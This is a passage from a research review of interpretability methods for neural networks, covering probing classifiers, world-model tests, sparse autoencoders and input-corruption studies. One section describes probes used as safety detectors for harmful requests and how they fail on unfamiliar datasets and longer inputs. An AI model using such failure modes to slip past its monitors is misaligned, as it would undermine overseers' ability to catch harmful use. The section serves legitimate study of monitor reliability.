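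In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patches, and the two halves matched only at the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern.

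Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network encode what could be one piece of information, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face. It is entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations.

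The difference between the networks remained when the researchers looked at the main combinations of units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these tests because the trained network's units might look disorderly only because the information lies in combinations of units. The random changes are stronger evidence against this objection, since they do not depend on a choice of units. The researchers chose the examples of single-weight changes to show both networks at their best, but released the full set.

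The comparison does not show that gradient descent is the cause, because the evolved network also differed in other ways: it started small, grew gradually and had no target picture. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same kind of evolution, when given a fixed target picture, produced larger networks than the original Picbreeder search did. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

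Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, provide evidence that gradient descent can produce more orderly representations. They first reproduced the disorderly result with a Picbreeder butterfly. They then trained networks alongside a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct their activations. They added a penalty that grew with the reconstruction error, which favoured regular activations. The resulting butterflies were nearly the same, with slightly less accurate bodies, but more hidden units had symmetrical patterns. The improvement depended on the random seed.

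The penalty also affected how fast a small transformer learned division modulo 97. With the most effective version, the median run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. Some versions helped even when the second network kept its initial random weights, so part of the gain may come just from restricting the activations. The faster and slower networks all passed the same accuracy threshold, so a score at the end of training would not have shown the difference in speed.

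For large language models, the hypothesis is still mostly conjecture. Kumar and colleagues report that in all three trials of each question, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. They take this as evidence that the model used separate mechanisms to add different objects. But a single addition mechanism would make the same mistake if an earlier step gave it the wrong number of geese.

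GPT-4 no longer made this error. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model's outputs can improve without its representation becoming unified, as the skull network shows. They are right, but then correct answers cannot count against the hypothesis. The studies they cite of the insides of language models are more relevant, because they found that the models do arithmetic with collections of narrow rules. Even these studies do not show that large models respond to changes in their weights as the trained skull network does.

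### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The skull networks produce the same output at every pixel, but most models can receive far more inputs than anyone can check, so an explanation that fits the test results may fail on other inputs. For example, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton explained the same paths by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law can also be used to answer questions that the ellipses can't.

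Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain, was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations, but the model's average squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

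To find out what the model had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some functions over others when the data fit several. They created many small tasks whose answers depended only on a proposed state, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planets. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each task and examined its answers on new inputs. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method retrains the network.

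If there are finitely many states and each answer is 0 or 1, the method has two measures, both averaged over many tasks:

- **Same state, same answer (R-IB).** Among pairs of inputs in the same state, the share that receive the same answer.
- **Different state, different answer (D-IB).** Among pairs of inputs in different states, the share that receive different answers.

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move right, move left or stay. "Right" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" lead to position 3. In one small task, the correct answer is 0 if the walker ends at position 2 and 1 if it ends at position 3. The table shows three models that generalise in different ways.

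| What the answer depends on | Right | Right, stay | Right, right | Right, right, stay | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Which moves are legal next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs form two pairs in the same state and four pairs in different states. The model in the last row treats all four inputs alike, because at both positions the walker can move either way or stay. It gets a perfect R-IB without distinguishing the positions, so both measures are necessary. In the experiments, each state is assigned a random answer, so two states often share an answer and even an ideal model would give different answers for different states only half the time. The researchers rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

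Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in such walks. All five always gave a legal move as their first choice, but their R-IB ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 and their D-IB from 0.68 to 0.92. The transformer scored lowest on both. All the networks were worse at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves than positions with different ones, which suggests they partly resembled the last row of the table. The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello.

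Orbital states vary continuously, so the researchers compared distances instead of exact matches. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks and compared its predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the gravitational force in about 9,000 systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the search was run on an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

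Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random selections from one fine-tuned model's predictions on one test set. More likely, no short formula fitted those predictions well, so the search found a different poor fit each time. Either way, the fine-tuned model had not learned to calculate force from mass and distance.

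### Blaming the fine-tuning

The original model might have used force to predict orbits and still failed these tests. Fine-tuning can overwrite useful information, or leave it unused if its form is hard to use for the new task. A model that passes may also have learned the state only during fine-tuning.

The oracle's success does not fully answer this objection. It shows that the examples are sufficient for a learner that already has the masses, positions and velocities, but fine-tuning might still fail to find those quantities inside a transformer that had computed them.

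Other checks make a simple fault in the fine-tuning less likely. The researchers trained another transformer on systems of two bodies with similar masses, and gave it part of each test orbit during fine-tuning so that it could learn quantities that stay constant, such as mass, but the results were still poor. On Othello, they varied the number of fine-tuning steps and the number of examples from 10 to 500 each, and the transformer never came close to 1 on both measures. On the five-position line, they compared the trained transformer with an untrained one that went through the same fine-tuning. The earlier training had raised R-IB from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered D-IB from 0.74 to 0.68, so it had changed how the model generalised without making the model follow the state closely.

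Vafa and colleagues also define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a function, so fine-tuning is part of what they are testing. That is a good answer for anyone who wants to adapt the model to new physics problems, because they would have to fine-tune it too, but it does not explain how the original network predicted orbits.

### Changing the inputs and the context

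In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the task setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. Neighbouring bins began with unrelated random activations, so the transformer had to learn from data which positions were close together. In the published model, a linear predictor recovered the coordinates from these activations with an R² of only about 0.86, and it is hard to calculate gravity without an accurate measure of distance.

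Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up quickly when such a model used its own predictions as inputs, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely solved this, and models trained this way predicted orbits more accurately than the ones with bins.

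Changing the input was not enough to produce a Newtonian model. The important factor was context length, the number of past positions available to the transformer. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position can be calculated from the force law and two successive positions a known time apart. The researchers tried to predict the force and the shape of the ellipse from the activations, using linear predictors.

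| Context length | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The long-context model appeared to predict future positions as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it. It was more accurate than the short-context model, so if the researchers had chosen a model by its score, they would have rejected the one that represented force best.

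These results show that the information is present, but not that the networks use it. Liu and colleagues did not alter the short-context network's representation of force to see whether the predicted position changed accordingly. They also used a simpler task, with one planet, a fixed sun and the same gravitational strength in every orbit, so force depended only on the planet's position. The masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' task.

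The original experiment showed that particular models, with particular inputs and training, did not learn Newtonian mechanics in a form that carried over to new tasks. It did not show that transformers cannot learn it, and the later experiment shows that a transformer can at least learn to represent gravitational force. But the researchers chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They did not show that a transformer would discover an unknown law without such help, or that their short-context model would pass the earlier transfer tests.

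### Taxi routes and detours

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a model on altered inputs without fine-tuning it. They first explain why checking that each next move is legal is not enough. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is seldom full.

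Their main experiment used Manhattan's street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One transformer learned from shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, and another from random walks. On new pairs of places, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then replaced some turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They also compared different routes to the same intersection. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes if the destination is the same.

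| Test | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe recovers the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |
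| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

The two models score equally well without detours, but the model trained on shortest routes starts to fail even when detours are rare. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 69% of its routes remained valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and if the test routes were similar, about 68% of them would have had no detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most routes invalid.

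The model trained on random walks handled detours very well, so transformers can learn to do this despite the failure here. Shortest routes give a model few examples of recovering from a wrong turn. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of route type, because the random-walk model was also about 17 times larger and had about 30 times as many training examples.

Success with detours also does not show that a model has a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They then took routes from the true map and introduced errors at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, so the number of errors alone does not explain the strange streets.

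## What a probe shows about information in a representation

A probe could usually recover the current intersection even from the taxi model that failed after detours. It is unclear how much this shows about the network, because the probe is also trained to make predictions and may compute part of the answer itself.

### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the usual procedure. To probe a language model for parts of speech, for example, a researcher would:

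1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the experiment changes its parameters.
2. Run it on sentences in which every word has a label such as "noun" or "verb", and save the activations h for each word at one layer.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from h alone.
4. Score the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h for each label and turns these sums into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe has one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

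The difference matters even for the two-unit network, where h₁ = a and h₂ = b. If a and b are unrelated, a linear probe for whether they differ can be right on at most 75% of inputs, while an MLP probe can be right on all of them. The network never compares a with b, so the MLP probe computes the comparison itself.

### Why a network cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information:

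I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R is the representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty given the representation, both in bits. A probe's average error, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label, can fall below H(T | R) only by chance in a finite sample. The probe with the lowest average error therefore gives the closest estimate of H(T | R), and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

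Taken to its limit, this makes probing pointless. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a sentence can produce more information about its grammar than the sentence already contains. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain just as much of that information, because the sentence could in principle be worked out from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language, and would give the same result for BERT, for any other network that keeps sentences distinct, and for the raw text.

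Real probes are imperfect, as Pimentel and colleagues found when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so context added only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT appeared to contain slightly less information than fastText. This is impossible in theory because BERT's activations also identify the word, so the probes must have missed some of the information in those activations. Context helped more with the grammatical relation between two words, but the largest gain was only 12%, in English.

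A probe can therefore measure how easily a certain kind of learner can extract a property with a certain amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this ease of extraction instead of information alone. It is also more informative about the network, because the later layers are limited in what they can extract too.

### Properties that the training task did not need

Even a property that is easy to extract may have nothing to do with the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used earlier to compare parse trees. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

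Researchers built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equal number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs, then probed both models for tense on separate sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

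The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would give 50%. The models in the first two result columns started with word embeddings (one list of numbers per word) from earlier training on a large body of text, while those in the last two started with random embeddings.

| Property | Pretrained, property varies | Pretrained, property constant | Random, property varies | Random, property constant |
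|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to probe accuracy, never lowering it by more than 2.6 points across the four kinds of model with pretrained embeddings. The probe cannot have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its training sentences did not appear in its test sentences.

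The starting embeddings mattered far more. When Ravichander and colleagues trained this network on all of MultiNLI, the tense probe scored 82.5% with pretrained embeddings and 61.4% with random ones. Much of the information about tense therefore came from pretraining, and a researcher who probed only the finished model could easily have attributed it to the inference task.

The automatic method for labelling tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably included some other tenses. An artificial task avoids this problem. Models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still identify the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models did the task equally well, but their probe scores were lower,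 which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

These results leave open whether the ordinary models used tense, but they show that probe accuracy cannot distinguish a model that may need tense from one that does not. Amnesic probing is meant to distinguish them by erasing the property and measuring the effect on the output.

### Random labels and selectivity

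A more modest question is how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, answer it with random labels. For parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a randomly chosen tag that it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then define:

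selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. These are percentages for its first layer above the word embeddings:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

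The large MLP could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. The first layer may have the higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read from it.

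Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. Random tags also lack the ambiguity of real ones, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of words, but it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences.

More seriously, the score on random labels depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained an MLP probe on random tags using activations from the language model GPT-2, and it scored 69.6%. When they reset GPT-2's parameters to random values, the same kind of probe scored 45.7%. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe has to identify the word, and the trained network made that easier.

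The two controls can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues also tried a method with no separate classifier. They trained a set of activations to place before the sentence, and GPT-2 itself then produced the label. On the reset network, this did barely better than always choosing the most common tag (13.1% versus 12.6%), so the method seems to learn very little by itself. But on the trained network its selectivity was 19.8, lower than that of either ordinary probe.

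### Smaller probes and shorter descriptions

Another remedy is to limit what the probe can learn. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, Hewitt and Liang's MLP lost only 0.1 points on real tags and became much more selective. Penalising large weights could also help, as could training on fewer sentences, at least for parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not reliably help. For an MLP with two hidden layers, moderate dropout lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

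Choosing how complex a probe should be is difficult. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word each word depends on, their simplest probe scored 89.0% and the largest 93.9%. The extra 4.9 points may come from information that ELMo encodes in a more complicated form, or from the larger probe learning the task itself. A linear probe avoids this choice by testing only whether a weighted sum can recover the property. If it fails, the network may still encode the property in another form.

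Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of extraction directly. Imagine that Alice has both the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, she sends them in blocks:

1. She sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
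2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end.

The total is the description length:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

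Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn a property from a few examples, the property has a short description because the probe predicts well from early on. If the probe needs most of the data to reach the same accuracy, the labels in the earlier blocks take more bits to encode.

Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's word embeddings, before any context is added, an MLP probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to describe and the random ones took 302. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes of different sizes and shapes. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the probes, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

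Description length still depends on the network, the probe and the data together. A long description may mean that the information is missing or that it is hard to extract. Voita and Titov's other version of the method helps here because it gives separate description lengths for the labels and the probe's parameters. Neither version tests whether the network uses the property. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties with shorter descriptions were more likely to guide a model's predictions, so ease of extraction may at least be a reasonable hint that the network uses a property.

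### Networks that have learned nothing

A natural way to test what a network learned in training is to compare it with the same network with random parameters. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's parameters above the word embeddings with random ones. Probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one, compared with 91.3% on the embeddings alone. Even a random layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's activations, which a probe can use. The description lengths differed more, at 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

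Li and colleagues found a much larger gap in GPT-2, where an MLP probe scored 94.0% on the trained network and 47.9% on the reset one. The models and probes differ, but a likely reason is that Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings while Li and colleagues randomised everything. "Untrained" can therefore refer to different baselines. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers learned, while resetting them as well tests the effect of all the training.

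Training may have contributed a lot even when the gap in probe accuracy between the trained network and a random one is small. A random network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, so a probe may compute from it a property that the trained network computes itself. A baseline of 95.7% also leaves little room for the trained network to do better.

*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) proposes a baseline that changes the assumed process behind the data but leaves the network's training unchanged. This requires knowing what the text would have been under the other process. That is possible in an artificial world but not in English, since nobody can say how English text would look if, for example, "dog" were an adverb.

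### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A random network shows what a probe can get without training, but the text itself may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting each score between two reference points. The floor is what a predictor achieves from a simple part or description of the input, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best that any predictor could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

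share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each input gave the results and their sampling errors. To weight the studies properly, the network also had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. One probe predicted the logarithm of the studies' combined weight from the activations with an R² of 0.64. The sampling errors alone gave an R² of 0.01 and the full input allowed 0.82, so the probe recovered (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 of the gap between them.

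The probe's R² fell to 0.40 on new data with larger sampling errors because those data contained less information about the quantity, not because the representation had broken down. The floor was now 0.09 and the ceiling only 0.47, so the probe recovered 0.82 of the range between them.

Garg also computed floors for several well-known probes of language models, using short runs of letters or words from the text:

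- **Places.** The spelling of place names alone predicted coordinates around the world with an R² of 0.61. Probes of Llama-2, a model from 2023, recovered 63–77% of the remaining headroom. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they are no evidence of a street-level map.
- **Truth.** For statements comparing two numbers, wording alone predicted which were true with 97–99% accuracy. But when Garg trained on these statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, wording gave 49% and the published probes 97%. Something beyond wording must have carried over.
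- **Users.** Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 94–98%, while the words of the conversation gave 92–98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these traits, so the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them.

The result depends on the floor, which a richer description of the text could raise. Garg could not estimate the ceilings for these language-model probes and set them to 1, which can only make the share recovered too low. Where researchers do estimate the ceiling, too low an estimate makes the share too high. A high floor also leaves open whether the network holds the property, because the network could have taken it from the same obvious cues.

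### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Using a probe requires the researcher to choose a property to look for, but using a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept in the original network. To check, they use a language model to describe the texts on which a feature is active, then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active.

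Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the untrained-network test to this method using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, features from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when they gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

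In random networks, most features were active on only one or a few words, while features of the trained network became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though it requires no learning. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot show that sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, though they don't rule out a difference.

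*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37° of a random starting direction. Its descriptions scored about 0.87, against 0.90 for an unrestricted autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its language, the restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the unrestricted one 0.72.

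These features could still adapt a good deal. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions matters for that test. It mattered less for a test based on the single feature that best predicts a concept, where fixed directions could match learned ones at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

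Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. How well an autoencoder reconstructs activations is therefore poor evidence that it has found the features that make them up.

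### Probes as detectors

For some purposes it does not matter whether the network uses the information. A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks needs to know only whether a request is harmful, so its detector can use any reliable sign of harm in the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such a detector for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It takes much less computation than having a second language model read each request, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

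A detector has to work on requests unlike those in its training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious inputs on several models. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same datasets but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Some probes were wrong on almost every example from the other datasets, so the cues they had learned must have been associated with the opposite label there.

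Training does not prevent a probe from using features that are merely correlated with its target. Suppose one number in the activations is high when a request is harmful, and another is high when it contains the word "exploit". If the two usually go together in the training data, a probe that adds them will separate the classes more clearly than one that uses harmfulness alone. But it will also flag a harmless history essay that contains "exploit", and it may miss an attack described in other words. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that, in general, a classifier rarely learns to ignore a feature that is correlated with its target.

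A probe can fail when its inputs change in ways unrelated to the subject of the request. The Gemini probes, for example, failed to generalise from short inputs to long ones. The developers looked for ways to fix this without also training on long inputs, which can achieve similar results but made training more than ten times as expensive.

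## Corrupting the input and changing one fact at a time

To find out whether a network's output depends on information that a probe can recover, researchers can change the input without changing the network. They can corrupt the input, by removing or scrambling some of the information, and measure how far the score falls. They can also write a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in one chosen fact, and check whether the output changes as the proposed structure predicts.

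### Corrupting the training data, the test data or both

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) deleted whole classes of words from the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and corrupted its training examples, its test examples or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they deleted every noun.

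| Task | Nothing corrupted | Training only | Test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 87.9 | 85.6 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 70.0 | 47.3 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Does the text answer the question? | 92.6 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 82.0 |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 91.3 | 86.7 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
| Review, positive or negative | 94.6 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

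Each kind of corruption answers a different question:

- **Training only.** Does the model need nouns in its fine-tuning examples to learn the task? On MultiNLI it hardly does. But the finished model may still use nouns, because it learned about them in pretraining and they are back in the test.
- **Test only.** Does the finished model's score depend on nouns? On MultiNLI it falls by 15 points, though some of that may come from the strangeness of text without nouns.
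- **Both.** How much of the task can a model learn from the words that remain? On MultiNLI it reaches 77.5%, where guessing would give about a third, so many of the pairs can't require nouns.

The last two columns differ by 4.6 points on MultiNLI and 11.6 on the paired questions, which shows roughly how much harm the strangeness of the corrupted input does. The estimate is rough because a model trained without nouns may learn to use other words that the original model ignored. On RTE, the model trained on corrupted input scored 47.3% on both versions of the test. These identical scores, slightly below chance for two labels, suggest that the model gave the same answer every time.

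### Three confounds

Unfamiliar inputs can make a network look more dependent on the missing information than it is. Two other problems have the opposite effect.

Corrupted text may still contain enough information for the network to work out what is missing. Talman and colleagues tested this by hiding one noun in each sentence of a paraphrase task and having RoBERTa predict it. RoBERTa was correct 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were removed. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%.

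The other is redundant cues, meaning other facts that lead to the same answer. Without its nouns, the review "An unclassifiably awful study in self- and audience-abuse" becomes "an unclassifiably awful in and", which is nonsense but still obviously negative. RoBERTa classified 761 reviews correctly without their nouns, and in 383 of them a simple word list was enough to identify the right sentiment. A network may normally use the nouns and fall back on "awful" only when they are missing.

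### Remove and retrain

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to deal with unfamiliar inputs, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They wanted to evaluate methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier's answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour.
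3. Train a new network on the altered images and test it on altered images.
4. Compare its score with that of a network retrained after the same number of random pixels were replaced.

The new network was trained on many images with missing pixels, so a low score cannot be due to unfamiliarity with such images. When 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, a retrained network still classified about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photographs.

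Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs but makes redundant cues a bigger problem, because ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the old network relied on. In the earlier example, a network has inputs a and b, and b equals a 90% of the time. If the right answer is a and the network copies a to its output, setting a to 0 in the test lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. If the network is also retrained with a set to 0, it learns to copy b and gets 90%. If b always equalled a, the retrained network would score 100%, and ROAR would show no loss from removing the only input that the original network used.

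### The dispute over word order

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tests how much a language model depends on seeing normal word order in pretraining, which one would expect to matter, especially in English. The researchers pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its place, then fine-tuned it on ordinary sentences. On tasks scored by accuracy, it averaged only 3.3 points less than a model pretrained on normal text. Even on PAWS, where many sentence pairs share most of their words but differ in meaning because of the order, it scored 89.7%, against 94.5% for the other model.

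A model pretrained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus scored an average of 18 points below the normal one. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together, and that grammar contributes little.

The researchers had shuffled only the pretraining text, so the models could still have learned about word order during fine-tuning. To check, they also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested the models on ordinary sentences. Scores fell only slightly on two tasks but noticeably on the others, so the models had been learning to use word order for those other tasks during fine-tuning.

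The difference was much larger without fine-tuning. In one test, models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject. The normal model was correct 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes could miss such differences. Sinha and colleagues also pretrained a model on text that they shuffled while keeping some neighbouring pairs of words together. A probe for grammatical links between words scored 78.2% on this model and 80.4% on the normal one, but this model scored only 61.3% on the verb test.

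Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffling had left some information about order in the text. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the less common ones into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. This taught the model that neighbouring positions are related. In short sentences, some words also ended up next to their original neighbours by chance.

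Some information about order remained even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves. They suspected that it came from sentence length, because some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences and so give a clue to where the sentence ends. To test this, they trained small models on randomly drawn words. The models learned a relation between positions when short and long sentences drew on different sets of words, but not when all sentences drew on the same set.

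They also trained a probe to tell which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for one with no information about position. This shows that the shuffled model encodes where the words in its input are, but not that it encodes which orders are grammatical, and the verb test suggests that it mostly does not.

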